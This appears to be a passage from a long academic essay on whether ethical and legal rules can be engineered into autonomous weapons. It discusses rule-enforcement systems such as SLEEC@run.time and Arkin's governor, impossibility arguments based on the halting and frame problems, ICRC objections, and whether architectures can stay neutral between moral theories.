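These are defeasible rules, since each exception defeats what comes before it. But the exceptions work only in order. If $C_0$ is the starting condition and $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are the exceptions, the robot carries out obligation $O_i$ when

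$$C_0 \land C_1 \land \dots \land C_i \land \lnot C_{i+1}$$

The last obligation has no $C_{i+1}$ to check. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts their back, the first exception doesn't apply, so the robot never checks the one about physical problems. It waits a minute and shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary software to handle severe problems.

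The same structure would be dangerous in a weapon. Consider the rule "attack an enemy vehicle, unless civilians are nearby, in which case ask the commander, unless the crew has surrendered, in which case hold fire". If the crew has surrendered and no civilians are nearby, a weapon following this rule would attack, although most people reading the rule in English would expect it to hold fire.

De Sanctis and colleagues also let the authors of a rule say where or when it applies. The software joins this scope to the starting condition:

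$$\text{TrainingTime} \land \lnot\text{Exercising} \land \dots$$

The first part is a context guard, a formula that switches a rule on only in a certain context. This would suit ROE, since they often depend on place and time. It also addresses a weakness that Nallur found in a method for proving that an autonomous aircraft picks the least unethical plan. The method assumed that the aircraft would only ever be in one foreseen context. However, the machine can be wrong about whether a guard is true. A weapon with the wrong position or time could switch off a prohibition that should apply. And if no guard is true, no guarded rule applies, so a weapon would need an unguarded rule that requires it to hold fire.

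### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues built a system called SLEEC@run.time. Its compiler turns the rules into an Abstract State Machine, a formal model of how a system moves from one state to the next, which a computer can run directly. Before anyone uses the model, testers try it on random inputs and look for rules that can never apply. They also check conditions that must always hold, such as that the robot never has orders to open and close the same door at once.

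While the robot works, the system repeats four steps.

1. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions. A temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
2. When a condition changes, an enforcer sends the new conditions to a server, which runs the model.
3. The model returns the obligations that now apply, such as "alert the nurse".
4. An executor translates the obligations into tasks. The robot's own software carries them out ahead of anything else it had planned.

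Since the model is separate from the rest, people can replace the rules while the system is running.

Four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the nine rules and suggested improvements. One rule stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One reviewer thought this was simply a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. They could all accept the rule despite their different reasons, and the executable model contains only the rule's conditions and obligations, not the reasons for it.

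In the main test, a program fed the system 750 cases with random conditions in place of real sensor readings. The system returned the expected obligations every time, taking 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. De Sanctis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the system effectively ensures adherence to ethical principles. They derived the expected answers from the same rules and the same interpretation of "unless" that the system uses, so the robot would pass the test even if it showed the next exercise to a patient with an injured back. The test does provide good evidence that the software carries out the rules as written.

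Speed shouldn't be a problem for small rule sets. In another 5,500 cases with 110 artificial rule sets, the model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It was under 300 milliseconds for about half the sets, including some with around 300 clauses. But the enforcement software ran on a separate workstation connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, and a weapon that could lose contact would have to carry it on board.

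The team also tried the rule about training on a real humanoid robot. The robot chose the right response to each condition, but the prototype couldn't yet handle delays and deadlines, so it didn't enforce the one-minute rest.

### What this means for armed systems

None of these tests involved a weapon. The military has some interest in the field (the Swiss defence department partly funded the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues), and Arkin designed his governor so that others could replace its reasoning engine. It therefore seems quite feasible to put one of these engines into an armed robot, but this wouldn't solve the problem of proportionality. Nallur doubts that any known ethical governor could make the inference that proportionality requires. HERA and the framework by Berreby and colleagues don't make it either, since people give them the number of deaths and the value of each outcome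 in advance.

To control a weapon, SLEEC@run.time would also have to enforce its rules differently. It lets the robot get into an ethically doubtful situation and then steers it out, which works if the problem is an open door or a tired patient. But a weapon might fire in the 76 milliseconds before the order to stop arrives, and no later obligation could undo that. The system would have to keep the trigger locked until the engine had returned its result, as Arkin's governor does.

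## The case that conduct rules cannot be engineered into a weapon

The designers of rule-following systems have mostly tested them on rules they chose and facts they supplied. Opponents have little reason to dispute the results, but they doubt that anyone could or should build a system to apply the law of war on a real battlefield.

Some opponents argue that building rules of conduct into autonomous weapons is impossible, or much harder than engineers think, or that the finished software would be too insecure to use. Better engineering could in principle prove them wrong. It would not resolve other opponents' objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it follows every rule perfectly.

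### Three difficulties in following the law

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022), of the US Military Academy at West Point, assumes that an autonomous weapon is morally acceptable only if it can follow the law of war, and asks what that ability involves. He argues that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires of them. People underrate this understanding because it comes so naturally to them, and machines have mostly lacked it.

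The first difficulty he raises is that legal rules are of different kinds. A computer command might have a machine write 0 whenever it reads 1. It has one condition and one action, so anyone who understands it knows how to apply it, but an operating system may need around 100 million lines of such commands. A rule like "treat people with respect" covers countless situations in four words, without specifying what to do in any of them. Laws fall everywhere between these extremes. Rules also differ in whether they require an action or only permit it. In chess, white *must* move first, but a player *may* castle.

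Engineers can reply that a weapon doesn't need every kind of rule. Arkin's governor uses only two kinds, but this leaves out warnings to civilians and permissions that a commander may decline to use.

The meaning of legal words also shifts with context. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. Schieman cites research that links the everyday use of the word to social norms, which vary between communities. He also gives the example of telling his son not to hit people. He means something like "unless they are hurting you", but finds that he can't specify the exceptions exactly.

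He wrote this when ChatGPT was new, and he acknowledged that larger models might develop new abilities. Language models have since become much better at interpreting ordinary wording in context, so software may well be able to handle a word like "reasonable". But understanding the word doesn't settle how strict the standard should be, and even competent lawyers disagree about that.

His third difficulty, which he calls global reasoning, is that people rarely apply a law on its own. Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". In its 1956 field manual, the US Army interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head. To get that from the article, a reader also has to know how states have interpreted it, and interpretations change over time.

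Rules can also conflict. The red cross emblem marks medical vehicles as protected. According to Schieman, rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. These attacks may have complied with the rule about markings while defeating its purpose of helping the wounded.

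Lawyers can do some of this reasoning beforehand. They can write "no assassinations" into the rule set, so the weapon never needs to derive it from Article 23(b). This works well for settled interpretations but less well for a case that nobody foresaw, such as the first unmarked ambulance. The governor also has to classify a situation correctly before any coded rule can apply to it, as Spiegel (2024) points out in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*.

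Schieman himself considers another reply, that perhaps a weapon only needs to *comply* with the law, whether or not it follows rules in any deeper sense. He has some sympathy with this, but he worries about machines that learn lawful behaviour from examples. Instead of "never target civilians", such a machine might learn a similar rule, such as "don't target civilians, other things being equal", and nobody could tell from the outside. It might also fail in situations unlike its examples.

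These are good reasons to distrust a purely learned weapon. They have much less force against the governor, which contains the prohibition explicitly and blocks the attack because of it. So the argument from compliance still holds, but only for designs that use written rules and receive correct facts. Schieman himself thinks the difficulties are substantial but not insurmountable, and that only research can settle how far machines will get.

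### A choice that no program can always make

The only strict impossibility claim comes from computer science. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a case where one of two choices is clearly better, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. They prove that no program can always find the better choice.

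The argument uses a series of trolley problems. In the first, a runaway trolley will hit either children or workers, so there is no good option. In the second, you could shoot a villain who is about to divert the trolley towards the workers, but you can't know that she is about to change her mind. In the third, she does pull the lever, but you don't know that it has rusted solid. A person would fail in these cases as easily as a robot.

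In the final case, the villain is the engineer who wrote the software for a new automatic switch. She says she has reformed and hands over the complete code. A robot must decide whether to release her. She should stay in custody if any input would make the software send a train into the workers, and go free otherwise. The code alone determines the correct answer.

The halting problem helps explain why the robot can't always find it. Some programs finish and others run forever. It would be useful to have a checker $H$ that correctly determines, for any program $P$ and input $x$, whether $P$ eventually stops on $x$. Running $P$ answers the question only if it stops. If it's still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never.

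Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to a proof that no such checker can exist. Suppose $H$ did exist. Then a programmer could use it to write another program, $D$, which takes the text of a program $P$ and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts when $P$ runs on its own text:

$$D(P) = \begin{cases} \text{run forever} & \text{if } H(P,P) = \text{"stops"} \\ \text{stop} & \text{if } H(P,P) = \text{"never stops"} \end{cases}$$

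When $D$ is given its own text as input, it runs forever if $H$ predicts that it will stop, and stops if $H$ predicts that it will run forever. $H$ is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

The engineer can build this problem into her switch. For any program $B$, she can write software that reads an input of $n$ characters, runs $B$ for $n$ steps, and sends the train towards the workers only if $B$ has stopped by then. Her software always finishes quickly. But if $B$ stops after a million steps, an input of a million characters kills the workers, and if $B$ never stops, no input does. A robot that could judge every such switch correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

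Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some self-driving convoys to make them crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect their software, and must use deadly force if and only if it is malicious.

The proof is sound, but an ordinary conduct rule has a different structure. The Geneva rule on hospitals, for example, depends on only four true-or-false facts. That makes $2^4 = 16$ possible cases, few enough for a person to check, and the rule forbids the attack in 7 of them. Arkin's prototype uses equally simple logic, so it always reaches a verdict. The problem arises only if a verdict depends on everything that some other program might ever do, which is true of few rules of war.

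Limiting the inputs also removes the strict impossibility. If the switch accepts at most 20 binary digits and always finishes within a known time, the robot can try all of the roughly 2.1 million inputs. With exactly 100 digits, there are about $10^{30}$ inputs, which would take some 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Even with a limit, then, the check can take too long to be practical, unless the programmer writes the code in a form that allows a shorter proof.

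A safe default also helps because a designer can choose how a checker fails. Any checker must sometimes call a dangerous program safe, call a safe program dangerous, or fail to answer. Suppose the drone tries one input after another on a simulated autopilot and attacks only after it finds one that causes a crash. If the simulation is accurate, the drone never attacks a harmless convoy, though it may still be searching when a malicious convoy crashes. The theorem therefore allows a weapon that never breaks a prohibition, though not one that is always right. But holding fire doesn't solve the problem if the rules also require the drone to protect the passengers.

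Englert and colleagues concede much of this. They call their situation artificial, leave open whether such cases are rare, and accept that checkers can work for some programs, such as those without certain kinds of loop. They even want the law to require manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification, which would make little sense if useful software generally could not be proved correct. They still think their result makes a strong case for a ban. That conclusion seems too strong, particularly as they make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. Their more practical worry is that a government could cite the theorem to excuse a massacre as a provably unavoidable exception.

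### Software complex enough to be ethical

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, is willing to assume that engineers will overcome every technical obstacle, but argues that their success would make the weapons too dangerous to use.

He starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter in a situation without examining all of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with three imaginary robots that have to rescue a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, but the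 bomb goes off while it is still listing the irrelevant ones.

Klincewicz thinks an ethical governor faces the same choice between acting rashly and computing forever. In Arkin's convoy scenario, the system "discriminates" the convoy and "determines" that an obligation applies, but Klincewicz argues that these words hide the hard part. A solution would probably need many specialised search methods, one for each kind of situation, and sophisticated ways of representing the world. Making the weapon ethical in this way would also make it easier to hijack, because complex programs tend to contain more mistakes, and an enemy can exploit some of them to take control.

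He sees a conflict here between two goals of the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive called for systems robust enough to minimise unintended attacks and for protection against tampering. If he is right, making the systems more robust in this sense makes them harder to protect against tampering.

The first half of the argument has a good reply. The people who wrote the rules have already decided what is relevant, so the rule engine doesn't have to work it out. To apply the rule about cultural property, the governor has to check whether the target is near a landmark, and it can ignore the colour of the walls. If it runs out of time, it holds fire, so a delay leads to a missed attack and not to civilian deaths. However, this makes the governor more like the first robot, because it won't check for something that turns out to matter if no rule mentions it.

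The other half of the argument depends on where the complexity is. A designer can keep the governor that controls the trigger small and put the complex software that interprets sensor data outside it. An intruder who took over the outer software couldn't delete the rule about hospitals, but could feed the governor a map with no hospitals on it. Separation therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Cutting the weapon's communications would help more. Klincewicz accepts that this would make the weapon hard to hijack, but objects that such a weapon would suit only stable and predictable places, such as a desert or the open sea, and would take people even further out of the decision.

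He also admits in his notes that philosophers disagree about how to state the frame problem and whether it exists, and that he hasn't explicitly considered solutions from machine learning. That omission matters eleven years later, because learned systems now pick out relevant information in many settings without deducing every consequence. Dennett's frozen robots are therefore a less convincing picture of what would go wrong. But learned systems are enormous and hard to inspect, which strengthens the worry about complexity.

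Nobody has the numbers needed to decide whether hijacking is a good enough reason never to use such weapons. Klincewicz assumes that hijacked weapons would do significantly more harm than undisciplined soldiers, and he acknowledges that this needs a more rigorous defence. Human-controlled aircraft and missiles also run on complex software, and armed forces accept the risk that they could be hijacked.

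### The objection that would survive perfect engineering

On 24 November 2026, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the ICRC (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should take the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. A few days earlier, after the review conference in Geneva, the ICRC had repeated that people must never leave decisions about life and death to machines, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

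Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, explained the reasoning in an AFP interview published in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026). He said that weapons that target people reduce them to data, which sensors collect and algorithms analyse, and that this machine process ultimately decides who lives and who dies. He also warned that a fighter may surrender after the weapon is activated but before it fires. A weapon that reliably recognised surrender would remove the second worry, but it would still reduce people to data.

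The organisation wants to ban only those automated weapons that behave unpredictably or target people. Cordula Droege, its director of international law, regards the targeting of human beings by machines as a moral boundary that nobody may cross, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian article that relays an interview with the Guardian. On this view, a ship's anti-missile gun could use a rule engine, but no set of rules would make a weapon that hunts soldiers acceptable.

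The distinction between attacking objects and attacking people is not clear-cut, because tanks have crews. The organisation's own working paper would allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks, and the people inside would die without anyone having chosen that particular tank at that moment. A defender could answer that the weapon has identified a tank, not judged a human being. That is a real difference, but it supports a narrower principle than "machines must not decide who dies".

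Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, gives a philosophical argument for the same conclusion. Killing is part of a weapon's normal use, so someone must always be responsible for the deaths it causes. A machine that acts within its programming can't be responsible, however complicated the programming is. It would have to be able to examine its own rules and reject them, as a soldier can refuse an order and is expected to refuse an unethical one. But a weapon that could reject its rules would be too unpredictable to use.

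Designers can reply that the weapon doesn't need to be accountable because people are. Bellaby determines each person's responsibility by asking whether they had a duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and how far they caused the result. A careful programmer bears some responsibility, while commanders and the politicians who allowed the weapon bear much more. One person's share doesn't reduce anyone else's. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists "erosion of accountability" among the dangers of these weapons. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which makes an operator accept each obligation by name, is at least an attempt to prevent that.

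But recording who is responsible for a weapon doesn't make it fair to blame that person. Bellaby objects that machine learning increasingly distances commanders from the weapon's decisions while leaving them fully responsible for those decisions. Explicit rules and short mission plans reduce this unfairness, but there is still no one who considers the person in front of the weapon and might decide to spare them. A governor can block an order only for a reason that someone wrote down beforehand.

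### Comparing machines with soldiers

Arkin replies to his critics that autonomous weapons should be judged against how people actually behave in war, not against perfection. A weapon that broke the law less often than soldiers do would be an improvement, even if it sometimes made terrible mistakes.

This is a strong answer to arguments that the task is too hard. Schieman suggests that soldiers may fall short of the law partly because it is hard to follow, and he accepts that all sides might be considerably better off with machines that complied. Spiegel also thinks robots may one day be statistically "better" soldiers, though she asks whether it wouldn't be better to use AI to abolish war.

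It is a weaker answer to Klincewicz, because an average doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 1% chance of committing an unlawful killing in a given month. The army should expect about ten such killings a month and will rarely see more than twenty. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a weapon share a fault or an intruder, with a 1% chance that every copy kills unlawfully in the same month. The average is still ten, but it comes from a thousand killings in about one month in a hundred and none in the rest. A state could reasonably prefer the soldiers even if the weapon had a somewhat lower average.

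The comparison doesn't refute the moral objection either. If the wrong lies in how the decision is made, a lower death toll doesn't remove it. But if autonomous weapons killed 50 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would have killed 100, anyone who still insisted on soldiers would have to justify the 50 additional deaths. Some people would accept that, much as they would refuse to allow torture even if it saved lives. Nobody has had to make this choice yet, because there is no good evidence that an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians.

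Arkin's comparison also leaves out a third possibility, a soldier whose weapon contains a governor. The soldier would decide whether to attack, and the governor could only block the shot. If soldiers break the law out of anger or confusion, the governor would prevent some of the killings that full autonomy is meant to prevent, and a person would still have to judge every attack and answer for it. This arrangement wouldn't suit a missile interceptor or an underwater vehicle out of radio contact, where nobody has the time or the means to decide. But for weapons that target people, advocates of full autonomy would have to show that the machine does better than a soldier with a governor, not just a soldier alone.

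## Can the architecture be neutral between ethical models?

The objections about human judgement apply to all the designs more or less equally. The designers also disagree among themselves, and one disagreement is whether people with different moral theories can really share an architecture. A claim that they can might mean any of three things:

- The format is neutral: people can write any theory's rules in the file without distorting them.
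- The procedure is neutral: the way the engine combines the rules and reaches a verdict doesn't favour any theory.
- The inputs are sufficient: the engine receives every fact that any of the theories might need.

Designers mostly demonstrate the first by writing a few theories in their format. The first is the easiest of the three to achieve, and achieving it doesn't guarantee the others.

### One attack under three rule sets

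Suppose an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy rocket launcher beside a farmhouse. An attack is forecast to kill two civilians and the launcher's crew of four. If the aircraft holds fire, the launcher will probably fire on a town, and five civilian deaths are forecast. Three users have loaded different rule sets.

| Rule set | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban on knowingly harming civilians | Block the attack if $P(\text{civilian harm}) > t$ | Attack forbidden |
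| Minimise expected deaths | Choose the option with the lowest $E(\text{deaths})$ | Attack required, if only civilians count |
| IHL proportionality | Block the attack if the target is unlawful, or if the harm is excessive relative to the military advantage | Attack permitted, if two deaths are not excessive |

The ban is a simple veto that the engine can apply to one proposed attack without considering what would happen if the attack didn't go ahead. The five people in the town therefore don't affect the result. Someone still has to set a threshold $t$ for how likely the harm must be before the attack counts as "knowingly" causing it.

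Minimising deaths requires much more. The engine has to forecast the result of holding fire as well as of attacking, and it needs a full list of the alternatives, because waiting ten minutes for the family to leave the farmhouse might be better than either. With four weapons, 50 release points and ten moments to fire, there are 2,000 possible attacks plus holding fire, and three such decisions in a row give about eight billion plans. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adds that an agent who could predict every outcome perfectly would still have to work out which was best. The user must also specify whose deaths count. If the crew's do, attacking leads to six deaths and holding fire to five, so the verdict changes to holding fire.

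Under the proportionality rules, the engine first checks whether the launcher is a lawful target and forbids the attack if it isn't. It then weighs the harm against the military advantage, a quantity that the other two rule sets don't use. The commander may still decline an attack that passes both tests, so the engine needs a "permitted" verdict as well as "forbidden" and "required".

Some theories also need facts about the attacker. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, list what software must represent to apply a version of double effect, including the agent's beliefs and intentions at the time of the action. Their version also lets the agent use bad effects as a means if they fall only on itself, and requires it to wish that the action were unnecessary. To apply this to a weapon, someone would first have to decide whether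 the relevant intentions are the commander's or the goals in the weapon's plan. Govindarajulu and colleagues also require a logic that can compare actions. The prototype of Arkin's governor uses a much simpler logic, which can't represent the agent's beliefs and intentions or compare actions.

### What the governor has already decided

The governor can enforce the absolute ban fairly easily if a user adds a prohibition on any attack expected to cause civilian casualties. In Arkin's convoy scenario, it would then have rejected the option that endangered the people in the taxi. But other theories conflict with moral choices that the governor's designers made outside the rule set.

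One ethical assumption in the architecture is that prohibitions come before obligations. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack, however important the obligation is. Someone who thinks a duty to rescue people can outweigh a prohibition would have to add exceptions to every prohibition.

The architecture also defaults to withholding force when no rule applies. If no rule covers the launcher, the governor holds fire and the town is hit. This default makes sense if killing people is worse than letting them die, as many people believe. But if only the number of deaths matters, holding fire shouldn't get special treatment.

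The governor's search for a less harmful way to attack also builds in double intention. A user can replace the rules without changing this search, which never compares attacking with the likely results of holding fire.

The search measures harm as "carnage", which the prototype calculates "in a utilitarian manner" from damage to buildings and from civilian, enemy and friendly casualties. Combining these into one total requires deciding how much damage to a house is as bad as a death. A user who rejects such trade-offs can forbid particular results, but the governor still uses the total to choose among the remaining options.

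Arkin's team designed the governor for IHL and rules of engagement, so these choices are reasonable, but they limit the claim that someone could load any other theory. A user could get round the limits by having another component compare all the options and post "this attack minimises deaths" as a fact. The user would then need only two rules, an obligation to attack when that statement is true and a prohibition when it is false. The governor would accept both rules, but the other component would do all the moral reasoning. Almost any format would look neutral if moral reasoning could be hidden behind its labels in this way.

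### Commitments in the other designs

In the Naval Postgraduate School's design, nothing a mission gains can outweigh its constraints, which suits a duty-based theory. A planner who wanted to minimise deaths would have to compare the options before launch, using forecasts that may be out of date by the time the robot acts. The design also assumes that only humans can bear moral responsibility, which is a philosophical position, though one most people would accept.

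The Amsterdam group openly makes one main commitment, that the legal tests come first and any ethical theory can only restrict the weapon further. Some of its other commitments are less obvious. Because the architecture averages harm, it cannot accommodate a cautious theory on which a 1% chance of 100 deaths is much worse than one certain death. It then ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage, not by how few people they harm. Its learned scores may also favour some theories. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on AI in general, points out that some moral theories may suit existing machine-learning methods better than others. Scores for outcomes seem easier to collect than examples of what respect for a person requires.

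The engines that load theories from files also have built-in ethical assumptions. In the Genet format, a single label marks a whole theory as consequentialist or not. IHL both absolutely forbids targeting civilians and requires weighing outcomes, so a single Genet theory would misdescribe part of it. The format also leaves out intentions, which Rautenbach and Keet thought would overcomplicate it, so it can't express the doctrine of double effect. Its list of what matters morally has no entry for buildings or works of art.

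Genet lets the user choose on whose behalf the machine reasons, and this choice can change the verdict as much as the choice of theory does. Rautenbach and Keet give the example of a smart home that detects domestic violence. It may call the police if it reasons for the family and decide not to if it reasons for the abusive husband. Similarly, two armed robots could load the same egoist file and behave very differently if one reasons for an army and the other for everyone on the battlefield.

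When two principles conflict, Genet's approach reports that no decision is possible. The weapon still has to do something, so what it does depends on its default. With an empty rule set, the governor would block the attack on the launcher, while the program by Berreby and colleagues would permit it.

A system that uses several ethical theories still needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner in which people rank the theories and the higher-ranked theory takes priority. In its example, the best plan under a utilitarian theory is to steal insulin, while the best plan under an absolutist theory is to wait. If people rank the two theories equally, the planner needs another method to choose between the plans. Neither theory supplies the ranking or the method, so choosing each is a further moral decision.

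### Can every theory be written as a ranking of outcomes?

If designers could restate every ethical theory as a ranking of outcomes, a weapon would need only one procedure, which is to choose an option that no alternative outranks. Philosophers call this restatement "consequentializing". In 1993, James Dreier described the method, which counts whatever is relevant about an action under a theory among the action's consequences. For example, if a theory forbids breaking promises, its restated version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

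The recipe depends on a broad idea of consequences. The book chapter *Going Algorithmic* explains that an act's consequences include the fact that the person did it, so one consequence of lying is having told a lie. For a weapon, the outcome would include the fact that this weapon killed a civilian, separate from the number of civilians who died.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that the restatement has limits. Let $R_i(A)$ be the options in a set $A$ that a theory permits agent $i$ to choose. A single complete ranking can reproduce the theory's verdicts only if the theory meets three conditions:

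- Agent neutrality: $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$, so the theory permits the same outcomes whoever is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: $R_i(A) \neq \emptyset$, so at least one option is always permitted.
- Dominance: if $x$ is permitted and $y$ is forbidden in one choice, then $y$ is forbidden in every choice that includes $x$.

An absolute ban can fail the first condition. Suppose that one of two weapons will kill a civilian. A ban on killing civilians oneself requires each weapon to choose the outcome where the other kills. Defenders of the restatement usually respond by giving each agent its own ranking. Brown objects that many rankings would then fit the same theory, so the theory would no longer require everyone to maximise a single thing called "the good". This is a serious objection to a claim about what morality is, but it needn't worry an engineer, who only needs, for each weapon, one ranking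 that gives the right verdicts.

Dilemmas are harder to represent in a ranking. If a ban covers deaths that the weapon allows as well as those it causes, it forbids both attacking the launcher and holding fire. An ordinary ranking would permit the better of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. That may be so, but a commander would want to know whether an action is right or only the least bad when every option is wrong.

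Brown tests dominance with a theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one. If the options score 100, 80 and 120, the theory forbids the option scoring 80. If an option scoring 60 replaces the one scoring 120, the theory permits the option scoring 80, although the one scoring 100 was available both times. The theory is invented, but Article 57(3), the rule on choosing the least harmful of several targets with similar advantages, seems to fail in much the same way if, for example, advantages are "similar" when they differ by no more than 1.

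| Target | Military advantage | Harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 |
| Y | 9 | 2 |
| Z | 8 | 1 |

If software compares the targets in pairs, as the Amsterdam group's formula does, Y rules out X and Z rules out Y. But X and Z are not similar, so if they are the only two targets, this rule lets the commander choose either. No fixed ranking can give all three results, because one that puts Y above X and Z above Y must also put Z above X, which would forbid X whenever Z was available. Software could build a new ranking for each set of targets, but it would have to apply the original rule to do so, which would make the ranking redundant.

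Restating theories as rankings does have a practical attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Seth Lazar uses it to apply decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to a duty-based theory. A weapon is always uncertain about something, so this would be useful. However, *Going Algorithmic* notes that an absolute ban on murder becomes an infinite negative value. For any probability $p$ above zero,

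$$p \times (-\infty) = -\infty$$

so a one-in-a-billion chance of a forbidden death is as bad as a certain one, and the weapon can hardly ever fire. The designer can avoid this with a large finite value or a threshold for $p$. Both require a judgement about acceptable risk that the original ban didn't contain.

A ranking can also preserve a theory's verdicts but lose its reasons. Critics of the approach say that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, and that the restated theory reverses this explanation. An investigator might similarly object to a log that recorded only that an attack on a hospital "ranked below holding fire". There are also other possible common languages besides rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one could equally well "Kantianize" utilitarianism, by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises happiness.

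The debate gives only weak support to a universal format. Most theories probably have a ranking that matches them in most cases, but someone has to construct it, and doing so involves making many of the moral decisions that the format was supposed to leave to the user. A format that accepted any function from situations to verdicts would avoid this problem, but it would be little more than a programming language.

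### Theories that don't reduce to rules

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics and Kant's ethics, can't be restated as rankings. Virtue ethics is a problem for any rule set because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues explain, it focuses on agents' character more than on their actions. If one gunner spares an enemy out of mercy and another only because he fears being reported, the engine would record the same action for both.

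A programmer could write the rule "fire only if a merciful and just person would fire". The formula is valid, but nobody knows how to calculate whether its condition is true. A system could learn from examples of good conduct instead, and Govindarajulu and colleagues count virtue ethics among the theories that researchers have modelled in their logic. If it did, its moral content would depend on who chose the examples, and a lawyer would have no list of rules to check.

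Moral particularists go further and deny that general rules settle what is right in particular cases. They argue that the same feature can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. Enjoying one's work is usually good, but a gunner's enjoyment of killing makes the killing worse. A rule writer can add an exception for this, but particularists reply that the list of exceptions never ends and that no deeper rule generates it. Comparing each new case with past cases doesn't fully answer this objection, because the software still needs a general measure of similarity.

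But people who hold these theories can still accept rule-following weapons. Brown separates a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which people use to decide what to do. A particularist might think that no rule captures what makes killing wrong and still want a weapon to follow strict, predictable rules, because it is bad at detecting what matters morally. A virtue ethicist might think that a conscientious commander would insist on such rules. Both could agree to load IHL into the weapon, even though no file could state their theories. This may be the most useful kind of neutrality for armed forces, which need agreement on conduct much more than on its foundations.

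### The neutrality that designers can offer

A builder can't remove every moral assumption, but can declare the ones that remain. The builder would declare that the governor holds fire when no rule applies, lets any prohibition override any obligation, and adds different kinds of harm together. Users could then see in advance where the governor would depart from their ethical theory.

The builder can also make some of these parts replaceable. A user with an absolute ban on civilian harm could remove the table of acceptable civilian harm, and one who rejects adding up harms could supply a different search. But this requires more testing, since five replaceable parts with three versions each give 243 combinations. Some parts should probably stay fixed anyway. Few people would want a user to be able to make the weapon fire by default when no rule applies.

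Finally, the builder can state which theories the engine accepts. Each rule set would list the facts and comparisons it needs, and the engine would not load it if any were missing. The governor would reject a rule set for minimising deaths, because it receives no forecast of what happens if the weapon holds fire. That is much safer than loading the rules and returning a verdict based only on the deaths expected from firing.

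*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that AI should be compatible with a wide range of perspectives and values, but accepts that how people build a system may influence which values they can encode. For weapons, law and institutions also limit that range. Bain (2026) notes in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* that the US Defense Department requires its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A theory whose reasons can't be traced would have difficulty meeting that standard. IHL also binds every state, whatever theory its officers prefer. If a commander believes that a weapon should kill two civilians to save five even where the law forbids it, the engine should reject that rule, and its documentation should state that it rejects such rules.

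## How rules are written, loaded, stored and reconciled

Before an engine can apply a rule, people have to write it into a file and decide what happens when it conflicts with another rule. Their choices in both steps can change whether the weapon fires.

### From a written order to a stored rule

Suppose a brigade commander orders: "No attacks within 300 metres of a medical site in Zone 5." *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a way of coding traffic rules that would work here too. The coders first list the atoms, which are the smallest statements that can be true or false, such as that the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic. They then mark whether the rule obliges, forbids or permits, arrange it as an if-then statement, and translate it into a formal logic. The order becomes

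$$D:\ \text{InZone5}(x),\ \text{NearMedical}(x) \;\Rightarrow_F\; \text{attack}(x)$$

This means that if target $x$ is in Zone 5 and near a medical site, attacking it is forbidden unless a stronger rule applies.

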